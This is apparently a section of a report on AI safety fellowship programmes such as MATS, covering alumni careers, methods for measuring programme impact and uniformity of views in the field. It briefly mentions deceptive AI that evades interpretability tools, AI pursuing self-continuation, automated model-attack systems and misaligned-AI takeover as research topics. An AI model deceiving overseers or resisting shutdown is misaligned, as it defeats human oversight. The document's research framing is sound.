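### Apollo Research and Timaeus

Marius Hobbhahn and Jesse Hoogland both worked under Evan Hubinger at MATS in winter 2022–23, in a stream on deceptive AI. Each now runs a research organisation, but they credit MATS with different things.

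Hobbhahn came to MATS with a background in machine learning, including a doctorate, and experience in independent alignment research. Hobbhahn published several posts on mechanistic interpretability and then helped found Apollo Research in London. In a testimonial for MATS, Hobbhahn writes that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Founders need to know and trust each other, and at MATS Apollo's future founders could get acquainted and watch each other's research progress before committing to anything.

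Hobbhahn credits MATS for Apollo's team but doesn't mention the research question. The question may have come partly from Hubinger's stream, since his fellows were studying deception and Apollo went on to test for it. But many alignment researchers already worried about deceptive AI, and the 2021 reading course had covered it. The method also changed, from the study of models' internal workings in Hobbhahn's posts to the behavioural testing Apollo is known for.

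Hoogland's case comes closer to showing a change in the research agenda. According to MATS, Hoogland became interested during the fellowship in how AI systems develop as they train. Hoogland then helped organise two conferences, from which developmental interpretability grew. Timaeus, which Hoogland directs, studies developmental interpretability using singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn.

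A respondent to the 2024 survey, discussing Timaeus's influence on this agenda, wrote that something like it would probably have appeared anyway, "but we probably accelerated it by more than a year". The question was about MATS's influence, so the answer seems to credit MATS with saving a year, but "we" could also mean the founders, which would make MATS's own share less clear. The survey also includes a respondent's stronger claim that two conferences on singular learning theory probably wouldn't have happened in any form without MATS. The fairest reading may be that MATS helped a few people meet and organise around an idea that others would have reached later, though a year is a long time in such a young field.

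Both accounts come from people who did well after MATS, and neither covers the funders and colleagues who also helped. Timaeus could draw on an existing mathematical theory, and Hobbhahn had research experience before joining MATS. The programme may have been essential to both organisations without being the largest influence on either.

In 2025 MATS reported that 10% of people who finished its programme before that year had co-founded an AI safety or security start-up that was still active. Founders don't always stay, though. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi co-founded PRISM Eval after MATS and built a system there that automatically attacks models to find their flaws, but he has since left to start another company.

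### Former fellows who come back

MATS listed 46 confirmed mentors for winter 2026. At least five of them (11%) had been MATS fellows: Hobbhahn, Hoogland, Thomas Larsen, Nina Panickssery and Paul Riechers. The mentor list doesn't mark former fellows, so there may be more. MATS's *Paul Reichers* lists Riechers as a founder of the research organisation Simplex.

Hubinger mentored Hobbhahn, Hoogland and Panickssery, so at least three of the people choosing fellows in winter 2026 had entered MATS through his stream. They also mentor in areas that make up much of the programme. In January 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd said evaluations made up about 27% of the current round and interpretability 26%. He named Apollo among the sources of evaluations mentors, and Timaeus and Simplex among those for interpretability.

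Alumni also return in other roles. Hobbhahn was one of the advisers who rated prospective mentors, and ten former fellows marked research plans in winter 2023–24. Larsen is a guest fund manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which has paid for many MATS fellows to continue their research. The podcast's host also calls Kidd, who runs MATS, an alumnus.

Hubinger supervised Hobbhahn, who in turn supervised a fellow named Rich in the summer 2025 round and its extension, on a project about monitoring AI systems without looking at their internal workings. Rich is now a research manager at MATS. Claire, another former fellow on the staff, took part in two rounds and founded a mentoring programme for women in AI safety research.

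Most MATS staff were not fellows first. The organisation's team page describes nearly 30 research managers, including a former baseball analyst, an actuary and a diplomat, and hardly any of them mention having been a fellow. Hiring from outside gives MATS some protection against becoming insular, though research managers have less say over topics than mentors do.

Student organisers come back too, as Gabriel Wu of the Harvard group did. Sanyu, who runs MATS's application process, co-founded a university AI safety group. Alumni also mentor for programmes other than the one that trained them. Panickssery has mentored for SPAR, and Joseph Bloom, a fellow in winter 2023–24, has mentored for LASR Labs.

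MATS could make this easier to follow by marking former fellows on each list of mentors and naming who supervised them. The advisers who choose mentors would want to know if former fellows' share of the mentors rose from 11% to 40%, with most coming from three or four streams.

### Questions, methods or contacts

The evidence is clearest for contacts. In the 2024 survey, 63% of respondents had met a research collaborator through MATS and 54% had met a mentor or adviser. Contacts can affect research topics even when nobody intends it, because people usually hear about projects, jobs and grants from someone they know.

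Methods seem to spread as well. In 2023 a team that included MATS fellows and Lee Sharkey, a longtime MATS mentor, showed that sparse autoencoders find features in a language model that are easier to interpret than those found by other approaches. ARENA later taught the technique, though it may have picked it up elsewhere. Bloom worked under Neel Nanda, wrote a software library for sparse autoencoders, supervised a LASR project on them and now leads a team on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute. Bloom's interest in interpretability lasted from the fellowship through to the government job, though it may have begun before MATS.

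But fellows don't simply copy their mentor's methods. Of the three former Hubinger fellows who now mentor, Hobbhahn tests models' behaviour, Hoogland studies how models develop during training, and Panickssery's best-known MATS paper is about steering a model by changing its internal activity.

It is harder to tell whether fellows take on their mentors' questions. Larsen recalls learning a branch of mathematics before MATS because it was enjoyable, and having no independent view of which parts of alignment mattered. MATS gave Larsen a deeper view of the problem and a sense of what to focus on. A respondent to the 2024 survey wrote that the most valuable part of MATS was quickly absorbing how experienced researchers saw the world. These accounts suggest that fellows learn which problems to take seriously, but that doesn't determine what they do later. Larsen, for example, worked under two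 theorists, John Wentworth and Nate Soares, then founded an advocacy group and now works at the AI Futures Project.

Most alumni don't found anything, and their employers may have more say over their research questions than their mentors did. Kidd divides researchers into "Connectors", who define new research agendas and often found organisations, "Iterators", who develop existing agendas through experiments, and "Amplifiers", who help research teams grow. In a discussion of his *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd wrote that MATS mostly places people as Iterators. The share of strong Connectors seemed to have fallen as MATS moved from theory towards experiments, though their number had generally grown with the programme.

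A critic replied that AI companies' money was steering MATS. These companies have the most to spend and want people who are good at machine learning, the critic argued, so mentors look for that skill and MATS gets better at supplying it. The critic also claimed that half of fellows finish the programme unable to explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd rejected that figure, but guessed that the average fellow now spends much more time on experiments, relative to reading about strategy, than three years earlier, and thought this change was good.

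Neither of them offered data on what alumni work on, but they agree on how it has changed. If they are right, a typical fellow now leaves with skills that an existing team needs and works on questions that team has already chosen, while fellows like Hoogland, who leave with a new question, make up a smaller share of each round than before.

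## Measuring what a programme changed

If a fellowship reports that 80% of its alumni work in AI safety, it may have brought most of them into the field, or it may have admitted people who were already heading there. To measure what the fellowship changed, evaluators have to estimate what its alumni would have done without it.

### When a placement adds to the field

Suppose Hanna finishes a fellowship and gets a job on an interpretability team. If the fellowship had turned her down, she might have found a similar job six months later. In that case, the fellowship added six months of her work to the field, not a whole career.

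Without Hanna, the team might also have hired someone just as good. In that case, she has a job she wouldn't otherwise have had, but the team is no bigger or better. The runner-up may have taken another safety job that would have gone to a third person, so the field's gain depends on who was left without a job at the end of the chain.

To judge the effect on the research agenda, we also need to know what Hanna would have studied without the fellowship. If she would have worked on AI control, the fellowship moved her to interpretability, even though she would have entered the field anyway. But the interpretability team would have filled its vacancy with someone else. If that runner-up goes into control instead, the two have swapped places and the field's mix of research is unchanged.

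### What 17 programmes have published

In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no stake in any of the programmes, audited what 17 of them had published about their results. The 17 included MATS, ARENA, SPAR, LASR Labs, BlueDot Impact and the Anthropic Fellows Program. None had published a comparison group, not even a follow-up of the applicants it rejected. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their figures, and one gave a full cost per outcome. None had said before a round began how it would define success.

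Programmes that discuss their counterfactual effect rely on participants to judge it. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Someone who saw a one-in-ten chance of that could fairly answer "possibly", so the figure can't be converted into a number of extra papers. A more specific 2024 result is that 24% said MATS had sped up their publication by at least a month. MATS treats its 2025 survey as evidence about the upper bound of its impact, because successful alumni are more likely to reply.

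Thomas-Walters was struck that 30% of MATS alumni would have taken part without a stipend. She argued that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway. That may be true of some, but others might work unpaid because they can't get a good mentor any other way.

Her audit covers only what programmes have made public. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but has not released the results. He doubted that an outside evaluator would necessarily do better, since judging this work takes detailed knowledge of the research. Other readers answered that knowing what is good for AI safety and knowing how to measure a programme's effect are different skills. Both points seem right, and if the funder published its analyses, people with either skill could check them.

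ML4Good, which runs short bootcamps and wasn't in the audit, responded by publishing an assessment it had already used in a funding application. ML4Good says the assessment includes a response rate, an estimate for alumni who didn't reply and a full cost per outcome. It chose its measures after running the camps but before surveying alumni. It had no comparison group but said it would aim to have one for its next cohort.

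### Estimating how many people a programme converted

Only one of the 17 programmes, AI Safety Camp, had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. At the camp, teams work on a project for a few months under a research lead. For *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin tried to estimate how many participants became safety researchers because of the camp. They checked the publications of 101 people from three online camps and surveyed participants from all the camps.

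| How they counted | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published on AI after the camp but not before | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |
| The same, without people who had earlier research experience | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |
| Called the camp pivotal in the survey | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
| The same, if the camp converted nobody who didn't reply | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

Holton and Yagudin preferred the 7.9% figure and gave a range of 5–10%, with 70% confidence. With only 101 people, chance alone would produce a range about that wide, so their range leaves almost no room for error in the main assumption, that the eight people would not have become safety researchers without the camp. All eight had applied to an AI safety programme, so some of them might well have become safety researchers anyway.

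The camp's estimated cost-effectiveness also depends on this percentage. At 5–10%, each new researcher cost between $6,000 and $60,000, depending on the camp's budget. At 1.6%, the upper figure would be nearly $190,000.

The camp's organisers paid for the assessment and could comment on it before publication. Two directors of Arb Research, the firm that carried it out, had attended the camp, and one of them, Gavin Leech, appears in the assessment as a typical researcher the camp produced. Holton and Yagudin disclose all this. Holton investigated independently and expected to find hardly any real career changes.

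BlueDot Impact used applicants' stated plans as a guide to what they would have done without its course. According to its *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact*, 18 of the 342 people offered places were already working on AI safety. BlueDot later found 123 of the 342 working in the field roughly full-time, an increase of 105. Twenty of those 105 had expressed no interest in such a career when they applied, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course. It credits the course with helping the other 85 find useful work sooner.

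By this stricter test, the course converted at most 6% of its intake, although the number working in the field rose by 31% of the intake. People's earlier plans are a reasonable guide to what they would have done without the course, but the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 may have interested some people in AI safety who had no such plans early that year. BlueDot had turned away 108 applicants, and could have looked them up online in the same way to see how many had entered the field without the course.

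### Following the people who just missed

Thomas-Walters proposes doing this systematically with regression discontinuity, which compares applicants just above and just below an admission cutoff. Researchers have used the method to study early-career grants and a start-up accelerator.

Imagine a fellowship that scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with at least 70. Eighteen months after the decision, 30% of those who scored 60 are working full-time on AI safety. The share rises steadily with the score, to 40% just below the cutoff, then jumps to 55% just above it. An applicant with 71 is hardly better than one with 69, so the fellowship probably caused most of the jump. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

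Share in AI safety = a + b × (score − 70) + c × admitted

"Admitted" is 1 for people who got in and 0 for everyone else. The term b measures how much better higher scorers tend to do anyway, which in this example is one percentage point per mark. The fellowship's effect at the cutoff is c, or 15 percentage points. Comparing all fellows with all rejected applicants would mix the two and make the fellowship look more effective than it is.

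The method works only if scores can't reliably separate people near the cutoff. To support this assumption, Thomas-Walters cites one senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior safety researchers, when they were new and again later. On a ten-point scale, the ratings changed by an average of 0.05 points, but with a standard deviation of 1.37. If the changes followed a bell curve, about a third of the juniors moved by more than 1.37 points. The two who turned out strongest were initially rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". The same person gave both ratings, and hindsight may have affected their memory of the early ones, so independent judges might have disagreed even more.

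*Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* reports that OpenAI twice rejected its author for an internship without an interview, and that reviewers harshly criticised the author's first paper. Such stories come from people who later succeeded, so they show that early judgements can be wrong but not how often.

MATS's scores seem to work better for broad comparisons than for close ones. MATS found that a listed applicant outscored an unlisted one 82% of the time in the whole empirical pool, and about two-thirds of the time among people who had reached the streams. The 82% figure overstates how well the scores work, because many of the unlisted applicants had not reached a stream due to their scores.

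Tracking rejected applicants would also help show whether a programme's selection scores predict anything. However, according to *Difficulties in evaluating the predictive validity of selection tests*, the ideal test would use a random sample of applicants.

Most of the data already exists. Programmes have applicants' scores, and anyone can look up their jobs and publications online. Programmes would need applicants' consent, or a documented legal basis, to reuse application data, but future forms could include a consent checkbox. One reader also suggested publishing the definitions and planned analysis in advance, and having someone who doesn't know who got in classify the jobs. Both would help, because "working on AI safety" is vague enough for a programme to choose the definition that suits it.

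MATS would need to adapt the method, because it has no single cutoff for offers. Each stream ranks its own applicants, so the natural comparison is between the last people on each list to get an offer and the first on the waiting list. MATS did use a central score earlier in the process, but most people who barely passed that stage still didn't get a place, so comparing them with those who barely failed would make even a large benefit from the fellowship hard to detect.

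### Objections from people who run programmes

Regression discontinuity works well when the cutoff is a fixed standard. A person who rates applicants for ML4Good had objected that cutoffs aren't always arbitrary, because if only 15 of 100 applicants meet a fixed standard, ML4Good may run a camp for 15 although it could have taken 25. The method would be unreliable if organisers looked at the scores first and drew the line at a natural gap, because the people on either side would then really differ. The rater expected the 15th and 16th applicants to be much alike.

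Their other, more serious objection is that the method doesn't measure a programme's effect on its best participants. They suspect that the best three people in a camp of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make the biggest difference to people near the cutoff. She accepted that her method can help a funder decide whether a fellowship should take 70 people instead of 60, but not necessarily whether it should exist.

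Her reply is convincing about getting a job, but less so about founding an organisation. Marius Hobbhahn would probably have found work in AI safety without MATS, but he might not have met Apollo Research's other founders, and no comparison of people near a cutoff would detect that. Programmes will have to investigate such cases one at a time, by asking founders, funders and early employees separately what they would have done.

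Kidd objected mainly to a lottery, which a reader thought would give stronger evidence than any study of past applicants. Apart from the mentors' control over admissions, his main reason was that he expects artificial general intelligence within a few years. He therefore thinks that every cohort counts and that slightly weaker fellows would waste the best mentors' time. He also emphasised that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into the field faster, whether or not they would have got there eventually.

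Thomas-Walters answered that urgency is a reason to choose her design, since it doesn't require randomising or make any cohort worse. She added that a programme can measure speed by comparing how long fellows and applicants who narrowly missed selection took to get their first safety job.

She is right that Kidd's reasons don't apply to a study of past applicants. A small lottery might also be possible without forcing anyone on a mentor. A stream with three places could take its top two applicants and draw the third at random from the next two, both of whom the mentor had already agreed to rank. If 40 streams did this in each of MATS's three annual rounds, a year would produce 120 randomly chosen fellows and 120 people to compare them with. Some mentors would exercise their right to refuse.

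Following rejected applicants has another problem, with or without a lottery. Someone who narrowly misses MATS can try LASR Labs or Pivotal, or apply to MATS again a few months later. The comparison would then measure the value of getting into MATS at the first attempt, which could be small even if fellowships as a whole matter a great deal. Researchers should record what these applicants did next.

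Competition for jobs would distort the result the other way. Suppose 20 equally good applicants are competing for ten jobs in the field, and a fellowship admits ten of them. Five people from each group would have got jobs without the fellowship, but with it, eight fellows and two rejected applicants do. Comparing the two groups gives an effect of 60 percentage points, even though the fellowship didn't change the total number of people who got jobs.

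### Measuring a change of topic

The same designs can test whether a programme changes what people study. The simplest version would follow fellows and applicants who narrowly missed selection, and record who works mainly on, say, interpretability 18 months later.

Comparing fellows with one another would better isolate the effect of the topic. MATS could look for pairs of fellows who both ranked an interpretability stream first, one of whom was placed there and the other in an AI control stream. Both would have had the stipend, the office and the programme's name on their résumé. If the fellows placed in interpretability are much more likely to be working on it later, the placement probably made a difference.

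However, the stream may have preferred the first person because they already had more interpretability experience. To account for this, MATS could ask applicants which area they would expect to work in if no fellowship accepted them. It would have to hide the answers from the people choosing fellows, or applicants would name the area they thought their favourite mentor wanted to hear.

Small cohorts are a serious obstacle. Researchers commonly want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none (the 5% level). For a simple comparison of two equal groups, these standards give:

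People per group = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²

Here, p and q are the share of each group working on the topic. Detecting a rise from 30% to 45% would take 7.85 × 0.4575 ÷ 0.0225, or about 160 people per group. Even the largest MATS cohort in that period, with 120 fellows in summer 2026, would be too small.

| Share working on the topic rises from 30% to | People needed per group |
|---|---|
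| 35% | about 1,370 |
| 40% | about 350 |
| 45% | about 160 |
| 50% | about 90 |
| 60% | about 40 |

MATS put 63 people on its waiting list that summer. If it compared them with 63 fellows, it could reliably detect a rise from 30% to about 54%, but it would often miss a smaller one. Three rounds of that size would provide 189 people per group, enough to detect the 15-point rise.

Regression discontinuity requires more people than a randomised trial, because admission is closely correlated with the application score and the analysis has to separate their effects. If scores follow a bell curve with the cutoff in the middle, it needs about 2.75 times as many people, or roughly 440 per group. Asking applicants about their plans would reduce this number, since people's earlier interests explain part of what they do later.

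A small programme can use a control group, but the results may reveal little. Future Academy, a related programme for people planning high-impact careers, used one. The programme cost $229,726, or about $11,000 per fellow, which implies around 21 fellows. Its organisers had substantial doubts about all their results and worried that their conclusions could easily change within six months.

Thomas-Walters recommends pooling data from several programmes, although this makes it impossible to isolate any one programme's effect. Pooling could also hide effects on topic choice. If one fellowship moves people towards control and another moves them away from it, the pooled result could be zero. The programmes could avoid this by measuring whether people still work on their fellowship topic. This measure is comparable across programmes and indicates how long a fellowship's choice of topic lasts.

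A study that finds no clear effect should also report the range of effects that would fit its data. With 60 people in each group, a programme could increase interpretability's share by ten percentage points and the difference could still look like chance, so such a result wouldn't show that the programme had no influence.

### Whether the field still lacks junior researchers

Even a perfect near-miss study wouldn't show whether employers could have hired someone just as good. The answer depends on which people are scarce. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS Research, which runs MATS, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described plenty of talented juniors but too few senior people to supervise them. Because organisations can't spare the time to train newcomers, they mostly hire people who need little supervision.

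The number of newcomers has also grown fast. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. That is four or five times the roughly 500 technical researchers MATS counted in the whole field in early 2024, though many of the fellows work on policy and the field has grown since then.

If a lack of supervisors limits hiring, one more good junior applicant probably takes a job someone else would have filled more often than they increase the number of researchers. The same is true at some larger organisations, where Teichman's interviewees could supervise more people but were not allowed to hire them. Placement rates would then overstate how much fellowships enlarge the field.

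A fellowship could still be very useful to employers. According to MATS Research, the best evidence about a candidate comes from having worked with them, or from a trusted colleague who has, and fellowships provide that evidence. Some interviewees wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people. Others thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who works well under close supervision.

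The kind of researcher in short supply may also change. Interviewees currently prefer people who can run experiments quickly on an existing agenda. Most of the technical organisations expected people who can create new agendas to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine work. They also expected less demand for junior technical staff within two to five years, partly because experienced engineers are better at spotting bad code written by AI.

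These are impressions from a small group that MATS chose, and MATS has an interest in the finding that fellowships matter for hiring. When a reader asked how well its similar report from 2024 had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't formally checked. But the finding that juniors are plentiful is easier to believe, because it is awkward for an organisation that trains them.

Employers could supply much of the missing evidence. When a team hires a former fellow, the programme could ask the manager who else was on the shortlist and what the team would have done if the fellow hadn't applied. It should also ask whether the runner-up would have worked on the same project. If managers usually say yes, employers had already chosen the research questions, and the fellowship affected only who worked on them.

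## Judging and reducing uniformity in the field

A fellowship whose alumni all get good jobs can still weaken the field if they would all overlook the same mistake. Critics who call AI safety insular, as many do, may mean any of four things. Its researchers may come from similar backgrounds, hold similar beliefs about AI risk, use similar methods, or depend on the same few institutions and funders.

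A group of researchers can be uniform in one respect and varied in others. A fellowship could admit an economist, a physicist and a lawyer, give them the same reading list and put them all to work on AI control. Conversely, four computer scientists from one university might disagree about whether AI is dangerous and what would help. A programme that wants more variety therefore has to decide which kind it lacks.

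### Where researchers come from

Two surveys allow a rough comparison between AI researchers in general and specialists in AI risk. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) covers a sample of AI researchers, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 272 experts in a Delphi study, in which people answer over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's.

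| | AI researchers | AI risk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 85% | 68% |
| Women | 10% | 26% |
| North America | 45% | 43% |
| Europe | 33% | 36% |
| Asia | 18% | 8% |

The risk experts were also mostly men, but by a smaller margin. Nearly four-fifths of each group were in North America or Europe, and only two of the 211 risk experts who gave a region were in Africa.

The second group is much broader than alignment, though. About 45% of those who named an employer type worked at universities and only 4% at frontier AI companies. A fellowship that recruits mainly from machine learning draws on people more like the first group. If 85% of both its applicants and its fellows are men, the imbalance comes from its applicant pool, but if 95% of its fellows are men, its own selection has probably added to the imbalance. Programmes could show which is the case by publishing the same breakdown for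 applicants, offers and fellows.

The range of disciplines is narrow too. In the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed, a UCLA researcher who studies the AI safety community, says its members came largely from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. The LessWrong forum has a similar slant. *From paperclips to bombs* reports that 56.5% of its users work in computing and 67.1% are atheists.

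Much of this uniformity arises because a lot of alignment research requires people who can train and test models, but programmes also reinforce it. MATS's summer 2026 formula gave lower scores to research in distant fields, so some of the applicants who would have added the most variety never reached a mentor.

### How much researchers disagree

Beliefs about AI risk are less uniform than the field's reputation suggests. Between March 2023 and February 2024, Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts about what the first human-level AI would look like, how it might cause a catastrophe, what would prevent one and what mistakes the field had made. McLean asked them to give their own views, deferring to others as little as possible.

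*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports that seven of the experts thought human-level AI would resemble the language models of the time, while four leaned towards something quite different. Seven accepted, to some degree, the standard story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Others worried more about instability, extreme inequality or people gradually losing influence. McLean found more opposition to the standard views than expected, and concluded that the field was more divided than an outsider might think.

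The sample could overstate or understate disagreement in the field. McLean looked for people with different opinions and backgrounds, which would overstate it. But everyone interviewed took AI as an existential risk at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available, although several interviewees criticised it. The counts are also minimums because not every topic came up in every interview, so although two people rejected the takeover story, the other 15 didn't necessarily believe it.

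A larger survey from February 2026, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, shows a similar mixture among 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk. Their estimates of the chance that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%. The middle half fell between 14% and 50%.

They agreed more about priorities. Of the 59, 43 wanted more effort to go into preventing people from using AI to seize power. Only 15% listed technical safety research among the areas that most needed significantly more resources, placing it tenth out of 14. They were split on misaligned AI takeover, the field's traditional concern. Those who expected artificial general intelligence by 2032 leaned towards spending more on it, while those who expected it later leaned towards less.

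One commenter thought the survey partly measured an echo chamber. The organisers had invited people who broadly shared their outlook and circulated memos, some arguing for prioritising AI-enabled takeovers. They then presented the result as what the field's leaders believed. The commenter guessed that attendees represented about 30% of the thinking on the subject. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them, but accepted that the effect was real.

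The people in these two samples disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and how it would happen, and such disagreements lead to different research. They mostly agree that the risk is serious enough to work on. Someone who thought the worry was misguided would have had little reason to attend the summit and wouldn't have met McLean's criteria.

Programmes probably inherit much of that basic agreement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the event began, an audience at Harvard gave a median estimate of about 50% for the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment. AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The wording differed slightly and AI advanced a great deal between the two surveys, but the size of the gap suggests that such events attract people who are already worried.

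The added effect of teaching is harder to judge. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The experts who were least concerned about AI risk were also the least familiar with such concepts. Learning the concepts may make people worry, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about them, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations.

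Selection could add to the agreement at the next stage, for example if MATS used its risk-ranking question as a screen.

### When reading becomes an entry price

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jazwinska and colleagues, 2024) opens with a scenario about a student who could be Hanna. An undergraduate curious about the ethics of computing joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, and starts following online forums. The student then takes a job building language models and reads safety research from the same forums in the evenings. Eventually the student notices that one community has shaped most of these decisions.

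The study examines four places where that community forms and spreads its ideas: forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. Ahmed and her co-authors argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student persuaded by a forum post later writes posts too, and a forecast of imminent danger gives both writers a reason to hurry. The study describes one community and deliberately leaves parallel ones, such as AI ethics, mostly aside, so it can't show that AI safety is more self-reinforcing than, say, economics.

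Ahmed's account helps explain how a reading list can become a requirement for entering the field. Experienced people get tired of hearing that one could simply unplug a dangerous AI, so they expect newcomers to learn the standard answers before joining the discussion. Newcomers who find those answers weak may leave. The people who remain then share the assumptions behind the answers, and a mistake in one of those assumptions can affect many projects that look independent.

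Uniformity matters because teams that share an assumption can all miss the same flaw. Suppose ten teams each have a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw in a safety method. If their judgements are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.3^10, or about six in a million. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rely on the same assumption and therefore make the same judgement, and that their judgements are otherwise independent. Each team still has a 30% chance of missing the flaw, but the chance that all ten miss it rises to about 3%, roughly 5,000 times higher.

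The field has made mistakes of this kind. Ben Garfinkel, a governance researcher who later advised MATS on mentors, argued that classic arguments for a sudden AI catastrophe had conflated a jump to human-level AI with a jump from there to superintelligence. Someone who accepted those arguments as background reading could easily have overestimated the chance of the second jump.

Reading groups can make this worse if people skim. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* describes participants who accept the conclusions without understanding the arguments, and others who notice they are confused but accept them anyway. In McLean's interviews, four people said the field had too little independent thought. One of them, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that there were "lots of people deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring".

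The usual reply is that every science has required reading and benefits from it. Biologists don't debate with each new student whether animals can pass on traits acquired during their lives, as Lamarck thought. People who share a vocabulary can start working on a problem together quickly. A person can also do useful experiments without their own view on why AI is dangerous.

That reply works for settled questions, but AI safety has relatively few of them. Biologists can set Lamarck aside because they have tested the alternatives. Many assumptions about how advanced AI will behave still rest on argument, or on experiments with models that may differ from later ones. Programmes could mark each required reading as a well-tested result or a contested argument, and ask newcomers to accept only the well-tested results.

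Reading lists can also make beliefs more varied. The optional essay challenged one Cambridge participant's assumption about AI and goals, and helped that person think more independently than they would have with no list.

### The split between safety and ethics

The evidence on methods comes mostly from comparing AI safety with AI ethics, a neighbouring field that focuses on present harms such as biased hiring software and wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition. The two fields publish in different places and often cite different dangers, but both study how to stop AI from hurting people. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition of AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. That definition would include much of AI ethics, but they argue that safety researchers often talk as though the field were narrower.

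In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2026) measured the split between safety and ethics research by looking at who writes papers with whom. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 216 safety and ethics terms, then used a language model to remove papers that weren't really about either subject. This left 6,442 papers. They classified papers that matched only safety terms as pure safety, those that matched only ethics terms as pure ethics, and the remaining 9.5% as mixed.

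In the study, 83.1% of collaborations were between people on the same side. Chance would give about 51% for two groups of roughly these sizes, so the preference for same-side collaborators is strong.

However, the figure doesn't show how many people work on both subjects. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller report separate figures for safety researchers (73.5%) and ethics researchers (68.2%). These give the overall 83.1% only if every author counted belongs to one side, so they must have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side. If they left them out, the 83.1% describes only the more specialised half of the field.

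Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the links between the safety and ethics communities depend on a few well-connected authors. To test this, they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels while keeping the collaboration network the same.

| | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Links that run through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Links that run through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
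| Safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

A "link" here is the shortest chain of co-authors from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. The first two rows differ little, so most of the dependence on a few people comes from the network's shape and would exist between almost any two groups in it. The last row is better evidence of a real but modest divide.

These papers don't show whether fellowships contributed to the split. The two fields had separate conferences, founders and priorities before MATS existed, so programmes probably inherited it. They may maintain it, because SPAR asks each project to explain how it would reduce catastrophic risk, and a project on biased hiring software would be unlikely to qualify. The rule is reasonable for a programme with limited places, but it means that few fellows will learn how ethics researchers work.

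AI ethics and AI safety share more problems than their separate conferences suggest. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. Ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harms that had already happened, while safety papers tended to focus on future capabilities. Both sets of papers covered the problems of opaque systems, irreproducible results and weak governance. The safety papers came partly from a chosen list of 35 organisations and some individual researchers, and the sample left out blog posts, so it would miss some of the safety field's most distinctive work.

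The field also does little research that involves people. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed 93 experts from safety, ethics and related fields and interviewed 17. They saw interviews and other qualitative methods as valuable for explaining how AI causes harm, but the field rarely uses these methods, partly because many researchers don't know them. A fellowship could help by offering a week on interviewing and survey design, as ARENA does for interpretability.

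Nine of the people McLean interviewed thought the alignment field relied too much on abstract arguments, and four of them made the same complaint about its research. Since then the programmes have moved heavily towards experiments, and pure theory has become scarce at MATS. Evan Hubinger told McLean that theory had made sense when there were no capable models to study, but that the best work was now all empirical. He may be right, but if every programme follows that judgement, the field will have replaced one kind of uniformity with another, and fellowships will have helped to cause it.

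People can crowd into an area without being confident that it will succeed, as they have with interpretability, the most popular method in some rounds. CaML's *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?*, from a group that works on making AI systems compassionate, polled forum users on a series of statements in 2026. Of those who voted on the relevant statement, 84% agreed that deceptive AI systems would evade mechanistic interpretability tools. A separate panel of 14 researchers was more evenly split. Neither group was representative, and about half the panel worked mainly on animals, digital minds or extreme suffering, but the doubts are widespread.

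### Friends, employers and funders

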